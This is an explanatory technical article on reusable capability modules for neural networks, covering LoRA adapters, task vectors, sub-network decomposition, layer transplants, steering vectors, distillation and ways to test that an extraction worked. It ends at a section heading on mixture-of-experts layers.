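# Reusable modules of learned AI capabilities: how to extract, store, combine and check them

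## What a capability module is and how it resembles a software library

A capability module is a stored piece of learned computation that developers can attach to a neural network, remove and reuse elsewhere. One module might improve a general language model at writing code. Others might add a language that the model handled badly or store a robot's routine for opening a door. A module's file is usually much smaller than the model it extends. Modules resemble software libraries, which are collections of finished routines that programmers import instead of writing their own. Researchers on modules have adopted much of programmers' vocabulary, including "reuse", "interface", "version" and "dependency".

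A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a stored matrix (the *weights*), usually applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result to the next layer. The intermediate results, called *activations*, differ for every input, while the weights stay the same. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs fit the examples. *Fine-tuning* continues training from weights that already work, using a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The *base model* is the trained network that a module attaches to. A *policy* is a learned rule that maps situations to actions. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial, error and reward.

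This procedure does not give each capability its own location in the network. *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*, in Communications of the ACM, points out that gradient descent, the standard training method, typically updates all the parameters at every step, so arithmetic, French and politeness are all learned through small adjustments to the same numbers. *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of the field by Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), cites studies in which groups of neurons in ordinary networks came to specialise, but also an experiment in which networks tended not to reuse a sub-network for similar sub-tasks or combine it with others for harder ones. Splitting a network into its layers, channels or attention heads may not help either. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) consider it unclear whether these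 parts correspond to meaningful units.

Researchers have made neural networks modular in two ways. The older approach designs the network as separate parts. In 1991 Jacobs and colleagues described networks that weight the outputs of several "experts" by learned scores, and by 1999 reinforcement learning researchers had developed *options*, sub-policies that an agent can run in different orders. The other approach came from software engineering and splits trained networks into modules. Pan and Rajan did this for four small image-recognition problems in *On Decomposing a Deep Neural Network into Modules* (2020). In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules* (2021), they extended the method to a more complex type of image network, with one module per output class, and compared deep learning to programming before decomposition, when developers wrote monolithic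 code. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (2022) applied the idea to networks that process sequences, and *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) made modularization part of training. Their laboratory's retrospective, *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), still describes an ordinary trained network as "one dense block of weights".

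There is no generally agreed definition of a module. *Modularity in Deep Learning* (Sun and Guyon, 2023) lists autonomy, specialisation, reusability, combinability and replaceability as properties that different fields stress. For practical purposes, a module consists of stored numbers, an interface and a dependency on a base model. The interface specifies where the numbers attach, what goes in and what comes out. A language-model adapter, for example, is a small set of added parameters that changes the behaviour of a frozen base model. Its interface is a list of matrices inside the base model, which a developer can set through the `target_modules` option in the PEFT software library, as *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) illustrates. Adapters otherwise follow no common standard, and the public ones collected for *GRAFT* (2026), a system for reusing adapters across related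 models, differ in size, scaling and the matrices they attach to.

| Kind of module | What the file holds | Where it attaches | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference (task vector) | The fine-tuned weights minus the base model's weights | The base model's weights, by addition | The same base model |
| Adapter | A small set of extra parameters | Chosen matrices or layers of a frozen base model | The base model used in its training |
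| Expert | One of several parallel sub-networks in a layer | Behind a router, the rule or small network that decides which experts handle an input | The surrounding network and its router |
| Sub-network | A mask that marks some of the weights, often with their values | Inside the network that it came from | That network |
| Activation vector | One direction, as a list of numbers | The activations at a chosen layer, by addition | A model with the same internal representation |
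| Policy, or part of one | A rule from situations to actions | Between observations and actions | Matching observations and actions; a complete policy may need no base model |

### How a LoRA adapter stores a change

The adapter that recurs most often in this field is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Suppose a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction:

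W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the *rank* r is much smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. For an input x, the layer computes W₀x as in the base model. Separately, A reduces the k numbers in x to r, B expands those r numbers to d, and the layer adds the scaled result to W₀x. Training changes only A and B. It starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model.

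*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of the correction as r(d + k) parameters, compared with d × k for the full matrix. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 weights, while a rank-16 correction has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or 0.78% as many. However, this correction can respond to only 16 combinations of the layer's inputs and can change the output in only 16 directions. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that fine-tuning rarely needs more. On GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model of 2020, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank was 12,288, though this may not hold for capabilities beyond the tasks they tried.

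With rank 4 and corrections to only two kinds of matrix, the file for an adapted GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred adapted models then took about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. Nearly all of the 354 gigabytes is the shared base model, which is still required because A and B compute nothing useful without it.

A developer can add (α/r)BA into W₀ once, before use, so that the model takes no extra time to run, and can subtract it later to restore W₀. Alternatively, the developer can keep the two separate, which requires some extra computation but lets one running model serve users of different adapters at the same time.

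### Four design choices

LoRA specifies only how a module computes, which is one of four largely independent choices that Pfeiffer and colleagues use to classify modular systems. The other three are how the system selects modules, how it combines their outputs, and how the modules are trained.

A module can change a model's computation in three ways. It can alter the weights themselves, as LoRA does, add learned numbers to the input that the base model reads as if they were text, or insert a small function between existing layers. This last design ranks highest for performance in the survey, but it lengthens the chain of operations. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium, a small language model. Two versions of inserted layers slowed the model by 21% and 30% when it processed one short text at a time, but by only 2% to 3% when it processed 32 longer texts at once.

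A system can select modules, a step called routing, by a fixed rule that a person writes in advance or by a learned one. A learned router may switch each module on or off, or give every module a score. The system can combine modules by averaging their parameters, averaging their outputs, or feeding one module's output into the next. Modules can be trained together with the rest of the network, added one at a time as new tasks come up, or attached to an already trained base model whose weights stay fixed.

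MAD-X, a system for carrying language skills across languages, combines these choices by inserting modules as layers into an already trained model, with fixed routing and a language module and a task module stacked in sequence. The survey gives the example of Guaraní, a South American language that has no annotated data for dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which), so nobody could train a Guaraní parser directly. Developers can instead train one module on Guaraní text and another on parsing in a different language, then stack the two. A mixture-of-experts language model is built in nearly the opposite way. Its experts are layers of the network itself, and a learned router picks a few of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). The layer then adds up their weighted outputs, and usually the whole model is trained together from random weights.

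### Where the library comparison holds, and where it breaks

Capability modules most resemble software libraries in how they let people divide work. People who have never met can train modules for the same frozen base. Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* suggests that a healthcare team could contribute a module without sharing its sensitive data, and that a developer who discovers personal information in one module's training data could remove that module without retraining everything else. These are hopes more than results, as the article acknowledges. It also notes that some existing methods for coordinating separately trained experts need access to the training data, so the privacy argument doesn't apply to those methods.

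Versioning carries over too, at least for files. *Git-Theta* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2023) extends Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, to track model parameters. The Communications of the ACM article proposes version numbers like those used for software. A "patch" release would change only a model's parameters, perhaps a small subset of them, and cause no significant loss on the tasks that the model supports. The model could still behave differently on other tasks, so a version number can identify its weights exactly but not its behaviour.

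Modules do best at replacement. Subtracting one LoRA correction and adding another is quick and leaves nothing of the first in the base model, a cleaner removal than much ordinary software allows.

A capability module is harder to specify than a library routine. A sorting routine must take any list and return the same items in order, and a programmer can test or even prove that it does. A LoRA adapter's specification covers the shapes of its input and output (4,096 numbers in, 4,096 out) but not its behaviour. The Communications of the ACM article cites the software researcher Christian Kästner's point that one can ask whether a model is acceptable, but not whether it is correct. Good test scores don't make up for the missing specification. Lee and colleagues observe that a test set covers the possible inputs only sparsely, and that two classifiers with similar accuracy can disagree near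 the decision boundary, where a slight change of input flips the answer. They propose a specification for that region, which requires the parts of a decomposed classifier, taken together, to agree with the original on inputs within a set distance of the boundary, up to a stated rate of disagreement. This specification applies to systems that choose among fixed labels, but a module that shapes free-form text has no obvious boundary of this kind to check.

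Users get a description instead. *Adaptive Minds* (2025) wraps each adapter as a tool with a name, a description of its domain, a text query as input and a function that generates the answer, much like the entry for a routine in a library manual. In *GRAFT*, a language model writes such descriptions from the adapters' model cards, the short notes that publishers attach to their files. *LoRAWeaver* (2026), which deals with choosing among adapters automatically, calls for documentation of training data, intended use and known limitations. This information helps users find a module but doesn't guarantee that the module will work as described.

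A module also depends on its base model much more strictly than a program depends on a library. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, then added a fifth that its publisher had trained on the previous version, Llama-3. The two versions share an architecture, so the adapter loads without an error. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. A quick check on ten short prompts, which compared the model's next-token predictions with and without the adapter, did not single out the mismatched adapter. It was identified by comparing the base model named in its configuration file with the model in use.

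The paper attributes the damage to the mismatch. That is plausible, but the fifth adapter was never tested on its own Llama-3 base, and its weight change was nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four, so the adapter itself may have caused some of the harm. The paper also surveyed what users find when they search a public hub. Of the 62 adapters that loaded, 41 declared a different base from the one being searched for, but many of those presumably work well on the base they declare. The figure measures how easily a user can pick an incompatible adapter, which is as much a problem of labelling and search as of quality. An adapter that matches its base can also stop working properly when the base is updated, and *ReLoRA* (2026) treats keeping deployed adapters compatible with updated base models as a critical challenge for companies that maintain many of them.

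The last difference seems the most serious. A library routine runs only when a program calls it, whereas a LoRA correction added into the weights is used in the computation for every input, relevant or not. Aharon and colleagues also tested adapters one at a time, each on the base model it was made for. A mathematics adapter raised the score on the competition-style problems it was trained for by one percentage point, within the margin of error, and lowered GSM8K from 70.7% to 66.0%. A general-language adapter lowered GSM8K to 65.4%, and a comparable one for Mistral-7B, another open model, lowered that model's score from 49.8% to 36.5%. Calling an adapter only for suitable questions, as *Adaptive Minds* does, makes it more like a library routine, provided the selection is right. Adding several adapters into the same weights makes them less like library routines. When Aharon and colleagues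 added all four of their matched adapters to Llama-3.1 at full strength, GSM8K fell to 60.3%, and the score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 62.8% to 44.5%, even though one of the four was an adapter for code.

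## Extracting a capability from a trained model

The adapters described so far were modules from the start because developers trained them separately from a frozen base. Most capabilities exist only inside a trained model, mixed with everything else it learned, so a developer who wants to use one elsewhere has to extract it first.

A developer can extract a capability from a trained model in five ways: cut out the part of the network responsible for it, copy layers into another model, subtract one set of weights from another, record the model's internal activations, or train a small module to imitate the model's outputs. The choice depends mostly on the developer's access to the model. Only imitation works on a model available solely as an online service, because the other methods need weights or activations, and some also need a second model.

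| Route | Access needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out a sub-network | Weights and labelled examples | A search or training run to choose the parts | Good test scores, but different decisions on borderline inputs |
| Copy layers | Weights of two models with matching architecture | From almost nothing to a short training run | The neighbouring layers cannot use the copied layers' output |
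| Subtract weights | Weights before and after fine-tuning | One subtraction, plus one factorisation per matrix | The difference holds every change from fine-tuning, and compression may drop the wanted one |
| Record an activation vector | Reading and changing activations while the model runs | Running the model on example prompts | The effect fades on other kinds of prompt |
| Distil into a module | The teacher's outputs and the weights of a smaller base model | Generating outputs, then training on them | The module copies the teacher only on the kinds of prompt it saw |

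### Cutting out a sub-network

In a classifier that sorts photographs into ten classes, part of the network presumably helps recognize cats but contributes little to recognizing trucks. Pan and Rajan isolated that part by showing the network training images of one class and removing the nodes whose output never rose above zero. The resulting module tends to classify every image as a cat, so they added a limited set of images from the other classes to help it recognize images that are not cats. Recombining all of a convolutional network's modules reduced accuracy by 1.77%. Accuracy rose by 2.5% when modules were reused within their original dataset, but fell by 7.63% when modules from different datasets were combined.

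*Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* uses a different selection rule because nodes in recurrent networks rarely output exactly zero. This rule compares each node's typical activation on examples of the class with its activation on other examples. Accuracy fell by 0.6% when the modules were reassembled, by 2.38% when they formed a new model and by 7.16% when they replaced parts of an existing one. In both papers, modules work best with others from the same original model, which is a real limitation for building a library.

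The earlier image modules also needed as much memory as the full model, because deleted weights became zeros in a matrix of unchanged size. In *Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) instead removed whole convolution kernels. A kernel is a small grid of weights that slides across an image, or across the previous layer's output, and responds to a particular local pattern. Removing a kernel and the matching slice of the next layer makes the stored matrices smaller. The paper offers two methods for deciding which kernels each class needs.

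CNNSplitter treats the decision as a search. One of the test networks has 4,224 kernels, so each class has 2^4224 possible sub-networks. To make this manageable, the method ranks kernels by how strongly they respond to images of the class, gathers kernels of similar rank into groups, and keeps or drops whole groups. A genetic algorithm then starts from 100 candidates per class, picks the best 50 as parents, recombines them with a few random changes, and repeats this for up to 200 rounds. It scores candidates by

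fitness = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × difference

where accuracy is that of all N modules working together, and difference measures how few kernels the modules share. Without the second term, every module could score well simply by keeping the entire network. The grouping turns out to be essential. On one network, the reassembled model reached 86.1% accuracy with it and 27.5% without it.

GradSplitter replaces the search with gradient descent. Each module gets a *mask*, with one adjustable number per kernel, and a *head*, a tiny network of two layers. A positive number in the mask keeps the kernel and any other number drops it. The original weights stay fixed while training adjusts the masks and heads to minimise

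loss = classification error + 0.1 × share of kernels kept

Each keep-or-drop decision is made by rounding a number. A slight change to that number usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the rounding step has no useful slope and the gradient calculation skips it. A network cut down to recognize cats also tends to give "cat" the highest score on any picture, a problem Pan and Rajan also met. The head solves this by converting the ten class scores into a single probability that the picture shows a cat. To classify a new image, all ten modules run, and the class with the highest probability is chosen.

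Across four networks trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10) or house numbers (SVHN), the originals averaged 92.66% accuracy. The reassembled models averaged 89.77% with CNNSplitter, whose modules kept 56.76% of the kernels, and 92.09% with GradSplitter, whose modules kept 36.88%. A GradSplitter module needs 174.7 million operations per image on average, against 372.45 million for a whole network, so running all ten modules takes about 4.7 times as much computation as running the original. Qi and colleagues report that their composed models still took 28.6% less time than the originals when the modules ran in parallel. On average, the modules reduce total computation only when a user needs just one or two of the ten classes.

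The modules were useful outside their original network. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues took 90 deliberately weak classifiers and replaced each one's score for a single class with the score from a strong model's module. They had to rescale the outputs first because two networks' scores can have different ranges. On average, precision on the replaced class (for example, the share of "cat" answers that were right) rose by 17.13 points, and recall (the share of cats found) rose by 4.95 points. Recall fell in some groups, for example from 74.3% to 69.9% for one small network design.

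Another experiment used ten networks, each trained on a different, unbalanced sample of CIFAR-10, and combined the best module for each class into one classifier. This classifier reached 86.26% accuracy, compared with 81.01% for the best of the ten networks. The comparison favours the modules because together they draw on ten training samples, while each network learned from only one. The same design had scored 89.77% in the earlier experiment, where it was trained on most of the dataset.

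All of these results are based on test accuracy, not the stricter specification that Lee and colleagues proposed. When they applied that specification, they required the reassembled modules to agree with the original model on at least 90% of borderline inputs, defined as the fifth of inputs whose two highest class scores are closest together. Any two modules could share at most half of all the units they used between them, and each module had to be at least 30% smaller than the original model.

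Learned masks met every condition in only one of four classifiers, two for text and two for images. The successful one was BERT-small, a compact language model, sorting encyclopaedia entries into 14 classes (DBPedia-14), with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 0.36. When BERT-small sorted news stories into four classes (AG News), the masked model disagreed with the original on 21.3% of borderline inputs. ResNet-34, a convolutional network, and DeiT-small, an image transformer, both failed on CIFAR-10. In these image models, masks that preserved the borderline decisions used nearly the same units for every class, and masks that separated the units by class changed the decisions.

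The overlap condition detects a failure that accuracy does not show. A standard pruning method applied to the encyclopaedia classifier disagreed with the original on under 1% of borderline inputs, the lowest rate of all. But its modules overlapped by 99.4%, so the method had produced essentially the same good small network 14 times.

Lee and colleagues conclude that language transformers "largely preserve" their decisions when split and that image models do not. This somewhat overstates the result for language transformers, because splitting failed on one of the two text datasets. Lee and colleagues say the two datasets differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. Even where splitting worked, a single module may be unreliable when reused alone. Disagreement for individual classes ranged from 1.7% to 50.7%, and the total stayed low because the other modules, which would be absent in that case,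 compensated for the bad ones.

These results do not show that GradSplitter's modules fail in the same way, because the networks and masks were different, but a loss of only half a point in accuracy does not rule it out. Models that write free text also have no list of classes to split by. Even standard mixture-of-experts models, which are already divided into experts, do not split neatly by capability.

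### Copying layers into another model

A developer who moves whole layers doesn't have to decide which units matter. *Neural Organ Transplantation (NOT)* (Al-Zuraiqi, 2026) takes three consecutive layers from a language model, starting a third of the way up. It places them between a frozen copy of the model's embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, and its output layer, which turns such lists into predictions. It then trains the three layers on text from the target domain and saves them as a file. To reuse the layers, it swaps them into a recipient model and briefly trains them together with the layer on each side.

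This method locates the layers to extract but does not, strictly speaking, extract a skill, because the layers acquire their specialized knowledge after they are removed from the model. The files are also large for modules: 81 megabytes for GPT-2, 751 megabytes for TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and 11.6 gigabytes for GPT-OSS-20B. Hu and colleagues showed that an adapter for a far larger model can fit into 35 megabytes.

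The main results compare *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has for the next token, so lower is better. With 1,000 training samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the trained layers scored 17.33 on GPT-2, compared with 668.40 for LoRA. The scores were 54.15 and 460.41 on TinyLlama, and 34.56 and 98.37 on GPT-OSS-20B. Training was also much faster, taking 8 seconds on TinyLlama compared with 117 for LoRA.

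A later table in the same paper, also for GPT-2 and 1,000 samples, conflicts with these numbers. It gives LoRA a perplexity of 38.51 and transplantation 27.99, which shrinks the advantage from a factor of 39 to a factor of 1.4. The perplexity for full fine-tuning differs even more between the two tables, falling from 1,352.05 to 35.50. Elsewhere the paper reports a perplexity of 1.00 for two recipient models after transplantation. That would mean predicting every token of unseen text correctly and with near certainty, which suggests either an error or test text in the training data. The claim that transplantation beats LoRA by an order of magnitude needs independent replication before anyone relies on it.

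The design findings are more believable, because they compare transplants with each other. In GPT-2, inserting the layers near the bottom of the network gave a perplexity of 3.50, compared with 9.58 near the top. Al-Zuraiqi suggests this is because the layers learned to take input directly from the embedding layer, and a model's lower layers provide similar input. Three transplants in one GPT-2 did far worse than a single one, with a perplexity of 18.91 compared with 4.23.

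The main restriction is that the recipient must have activations of the same width, compatible attention heads, and the same types of normalisation and non-linear function. Al-Zuraiqi moved layers only within model families. The method did worse than LoRA on BERT and T5, two models in which at least some layers process text in both directions. He bases his claim that the file loads without loss on identical scores before and after saving, which test the file format but provide little evidence about transfer to a different model. As he says, using the file doesn't require the original training data, but the training after insertion still requires some text.

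Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Learning*, use a method that requires no training. They run two models on the same mathematics problems and, for each weight matrix, compare the average size of its output in the two models. They then copy the K matrices with the largest differences from the better model into the worse one. The two matrices in each pair must have the same name and shape, so in practice the models must be closely related. The experiments used two versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, and Google's Gemma-2-2B before and after instruction tuning (training to follow requests).

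The paper reports that copying up to doubled the weaker Phi model's accuracy and raised Gemma's by a factor of 2.33. Both results come from 50 questions and one random seed. Phi went from 6% to 12% when it could write at most 32 tokens, a gain of three answers. Gemma went from 6% to 14% with 512 tokens, a gain of four, while the instruction-tuned model that donated the matrices scored 30%. For each setting, the paper reports the best of five values of K, chosen on the same 50 questions used to measure accuracy. With so few questions, that selection alone could produce gains of this size.

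There is also a problem with how Yoon and colleagues choose matrices. They look for where two models differ on mathematics problems, but the models may differ in the same places on recipes and poems. Showing that the matrices are specific to mathematics would require the same scores for unrelated text. *Beyond Learning* shows that closely related models can exchange some parts and still work, but not that mathematical ability is located in those parts.

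### Subtracting weights

Where a fine-tuned model and its base are both available, a developer can get the complete change by arithmetic. The task vector is

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

where θ stands for all of a model's weights. Adding τ back to the base reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly, apart from rounding. Ilharco and colleagues popularised these vectors in 2023, and developers can also add several to one base. The subtraction requires no training and no data, and it takes minutes. The two models must have the same architecture, and the second must descend from the first, because otherwise the difference mixes the new skill with everything else that separates them.

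The result is as large as the model. For eight billion parameters at two bytes each, τ takes up 16 gigabytes. Developers can shrink it with the *singular value decomposition*, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here ΔW is the part of τ that belongs to one weight matrix. Each piece σuvᵀ responds to one direction v in the layer's input and produces one direction u in its output. The singular value σ gives the strength of the response, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest. The sum of the first r pieces is the rank-r matrix closest to ΔW, measured by the sum of squared errors. It also has the form of a LoRA adapter BA, with the columns σu making up B and the rows vᵀ making up A.

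Suppose the matrix representing a change has singular values 5, 3, 1 and 0.5. Its squared size is 25 + 9 + 1 + 0.25 = 35.25. Keeping only the two largest pieces retains 25 + 9 = 34, so the compressed module keeps 96.5% of the squared size.

The 96.5% score can understate what compression loses. Squaring favours large values, and the discarded part still has √(1.25/35.25), or about 19%, of the original's length. More importantly, the score weights all input directions equally, but real inputs use some directions more than others. Suppose the prompts that require the skill produce inputs with a component of 1 along the first direction, 10 along the third and 0 along the others. The first piece contributes 5 × 1 = 5 to the output, and the third contributes 1 × 10 = 10. Compression to rank 2 drops the third piece, which removes two thirds of the combined contribution on the inputs that matter,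 even though the score is still 96.5%.

Later layers can also magnify a small loss, and a slight shift can change the next token when two candidates are nearly tied. On the other hand, fine-tuning often changes tone and layout along with ability, so a module that keeps only 60% of the squared size might work well if the strongest pieces hold the ability. The percentage is still useful for a first guess at r. Comparing the outputs of ΔW and its compressed version on activations recorded from real task prompts gives a better numerical guide, but the only reliable procedure is to compress at several ranks and run the task at each one.

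Even a perfect compression keeps the side effects of fine-tuning. A task vector from a model fine-tuned on medical questions may contain medical knowledge, a habit of answering in bullet points and a change in how readily the model refuses requests, because subtracting the base model's weights does not separate these effects.

### Recording an activation vector

Some papers instead use "task vector" to mean a direction in a model's activations while it works on a task. These activation vectors are much smaller. One vector for a model with activations of width 4,096 takes up 8 kilobytes at two bytes per number.

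The simplest recipe compares prompts. A developer runs the model on prompts that show a behaviour and on similar prompts that do not, averages the activations at one layer for each set, and subtracts. Adding the difference during later runs pushes the model towards the behaviour. *Function vectors*, which Todd and colleagues introduced in 2023, aim at tasks such as giving the opposite of a word. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) summarises the method as causal mediation analysis followed by a sum. In outline it works like this:

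1. Write prompts that contain several worked examples of the task (hot → cold, tall → short) and end with a new word.
2. Run the model on them and record the output of every attention head, the components that move information between positions in the text. Average each head's output over the prompts.
3. Run the model on prompts whose examples pair words at random, so that they give no clue to the task. Replace one head's output with its average from step 2 and measure how much more probable the right answer becomes.
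4. Add together the averages of the heads with the largest effects. The sum is the function vector.
5. Add this vector to the activations at a chosen layer while the model reads a prompt without any examples.

If the model now answers "slow" to "fast", the vector works in place of the examples. The procedure requires only reading and changing activations, without gradients or training.

A function vector for antonyms selects an operation the model has already learned, such as mapping "fast" to "slow", from among the many things the model could do with the word. The vector does not contain a list of opposites. Function vectors are therefore useful for switching on a model's existing capabilities but a poor choice for adding new ones.

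*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why a single vector may be able to do little. In its simplified model of how a network learns from examples, the examples build up a matrix that maps inputs to answers, but one injected vector can supply only a matrix of rank one. For tasks that pair up two sets of items, the paper proves that such a matrix can copy its input or reverse its sign, but cannot represent a general pairing. A test on Llama-7B, an open language model, was consistent with this result. When a task involved changing letters to upper case, the vector often led the model to the correct letter but failed to control its case. The theory covers only one vector injected into a prompt without examples, so it does not establish what several vectors could do together.

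Newer experiments also show that these vectors work less well outside the context they were extracted from. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) extracts 36 vectors from prompts designed to elicit a writing style, then applies them to summaries and emails. The traits showed up significantly less in those tasks than in the original setting. A developer who tests a vector only on the kind of prompt that produced it will therefore overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

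*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) sets out several plausible explanations as hypotheses. The direction may overlap with those of unrelated features, so adding it changes them too. Steering adds the same vector for every input, although the right change may depend on the input. Different prompts may also need different strengths, with too little having no effect and too much causing side effects. The model may also represent the same feature differently in a new topic or style.

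The only reliable way to check whether an activation vector works is to test its effect on the model's behaviour. A common inspection tool, the *logit lens*, applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations to show which token the model would predict from them. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested 12 tasks on six models and found that function vectors could steer a model to correct answers that the logit lens could not find at any intermediate layer. Measuring the angle between vectors may also mislead. In a preliminary study on three tasks, more closely aligned vectors transferred worse between prompt templates (correlation −0.572), but the pattern disappeared within each task and came largely from two tasks on which the vectors barely worked.

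### Distilling a teacher into a module

When a model's weights are unavailable, or the model is too large to run alongside the module, a developer can still use distillation to extract a capability from the model's outputs. Distillation usually trains a complete student model. To produce a module instead, the developer trains a LoRA adapter on a smaller base model so that the two together answer as the original model does.

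Someone who can see the teacher's probabilities has more to work with than someone who sees only its text. Suppose that the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Training can reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the mismatch:

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.085

The result is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities agree. At each position in the text, the student learns about all the alternatives, including how reasonable the second choice was. This works most easily when both models divide text into the same tokens. If a provider returns only text, the student sees one choice at each position and has to learn from many finished answers instead. It can still learn a lot this way, especially where a program can check the answers and remove the wrong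 ones before training.

Al-Zuraiqi lists one drawback of distillation as its need for the original training data or a large body of unlabelled text. The developer must write or collect prompts that cover the skill, pay to run the teacher on them and then train the adapter. The prompts determine what the module learns. If every arithmetic prompt has two steps, the module may do well on two-step problems but fail on five-step ones that the teacher solves easily.

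A second problem arises when the base model is small. An adapter can teach it to imitate the teacher's style of explanation without giving it the ability to do the reasoning, so its answers look better than they are. Third, the module may pick up traits of the teacher that are unrelated to the skill.

Distillation is extraction only in a loose sense, because it leaves the teacher unchanged and the module may reach the same answers by a different computation. This makes little practical difference to most users, but a distilled module doesn't help someone who wants to understand how the teacher works or remove the capability from it.

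### Testing whether the extraction worked

The first test is to attach the module to a model that lacks the skill and see whether the skill appears. The model should have a low score before the module is attached, and the test should include enough questions to distinguish a gain from noise. With 50 questions, a rise from 6% to 12% has a standard error of about 5.7 points if one treats the two scores as independent, so the gain is barely larger than the standard error. With all 500 questions in the benchmark from which Yoon and colleagues drew their sample, the standard error would be about 1.8 points. The developer should also choose settings such as the rank, the layer or the number of copied matrices on one set of questions and report results on another.

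A control is just as important, because adding almost anything to a network changes its behaviour. The module should perform better than a meaningless one of the same size, such as a random direction for an activation vector or randomly chosen matrices for a transplant. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* mentions that earlier work on activation vectors used random directions as one of its checks.

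A harder test is to delete the module from the model it came from. If a sub-network really holds the ability to recognise cats, deleting it from the original classifier should damage the recognition of cats and leave trucks alone. Detaching an adapter from a recipient model shows very little, because it restores the old model by construction. GradSplitter's modules would probably do poorly on the deletion test. Its ten modules each keep 36.88% of the kernels, so the average kernel belongs to about 3.7 modules. Although each module is sufficient for its own class, deleting it would remove much of what the other classes need.

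A developer can run the removal test on the part of a task vector that compression discarded. In the example above, this means adding the pieces with singular values 1 and 0.5 to the base model and leaving out the two large ones. If the skill still appears, the compressed module doesn't hold all of it, however large its share of the squared size. Developers can't run this test on distilled modules, because these have no corresponding part in the source to remove.

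Performance on unrelated tasks should not change, and this has to be measured. When Qi and colleagues patched weak classifiers with GradSplitter modules, accuracy on the other classes improved in 83 of 90 cases, mostly because images wrongly assigned to the patched class were now classified correctly. Yoon and colleagues state that a transplanted model keeps most of its existing abilities, but their experiments cover only mathematics. Related tasks should be tested too, since the mathematics adapter that Aharon and colleagues tested lowered the score on a second mathematics test. Borderline inputs of the kind that Lee and colleagues used are useful for these checks because small side effects appear there first.

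The last test, and the easiest to forget, is whether the gain is more than a change in output format. *Beyond Learning* counts an answer only if the model puts it in a box, as the prompt demands. Unlike the base model, the instruction-tuned Gemma was trained to follow such instructions, so some of the four extra correct answers may come from putting answers in boxes more reliably. The length limit also affects scores. Without any transplant, the older Phi model scored 6% with a limit of 32 tokens and 36% with a limit of 512, so under the tighter limit any change that shortened its answers would have looked like better mathematics.

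A developer can check in two easy ways whether a module's gain comes mainly from learning the answer format. One is to score the answers again with a method that accepts any layout. The other is to give the unmodified model a few examples of the required format in its prompt. A stronger check is to train a second module on answers that are correctly formatted but wrong. If the second module produces most of the same gain, the first has mainly learned how to write answers and very little about how to find them.

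## Training a language model so that its parts can be separated

Cutting, copying, subtracting and distilling all start with a finished model, in which ordinary training has already mixed the capabilities together. The journalist Will Knight compared getting data out of a trained model to recovering the eggs from a finished cake (quoted in the Allen Institute for AI's newsletter; Ai2, 2025).

Someone who controls the training can instead decide how to divide the model into parts before the parts learn anything. Ai2 and university researchers have published three methods for doing this: FlexOlmo in July 2025, BAR in April 2026 and EMO in May 2026. The developers measured the results themselves, on models with at most 37 billion parameters. Frontier models routinely reach trillions, according to Ai2's blog post *EMO* (2026).

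Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, trained an ordinary mixture-of-experts model to test whether its many small networks, or experts, could already be separated by subject. The model had 128 experts in each layer, and keeping only the 32 most relevant to a subject lowered scores by about 10 percentage points. A more elaborate way of choosing experts helped when many were kept, but performance still fell sharply as the number shrank.

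The problem is that the experts had specialised in types of words rather than subjects. When Wang and colleagues grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In Ai2's example, a health article is grouped with every other text that uses "the" or "your", so there is no set of medical experts to keep. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026), a pre-registered test on Command A+, an open model from Cohere with 218 billion parameters, likewise concluded that the apparent modularity of its experts mostly disappears.

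### The mixture-of-experts layer

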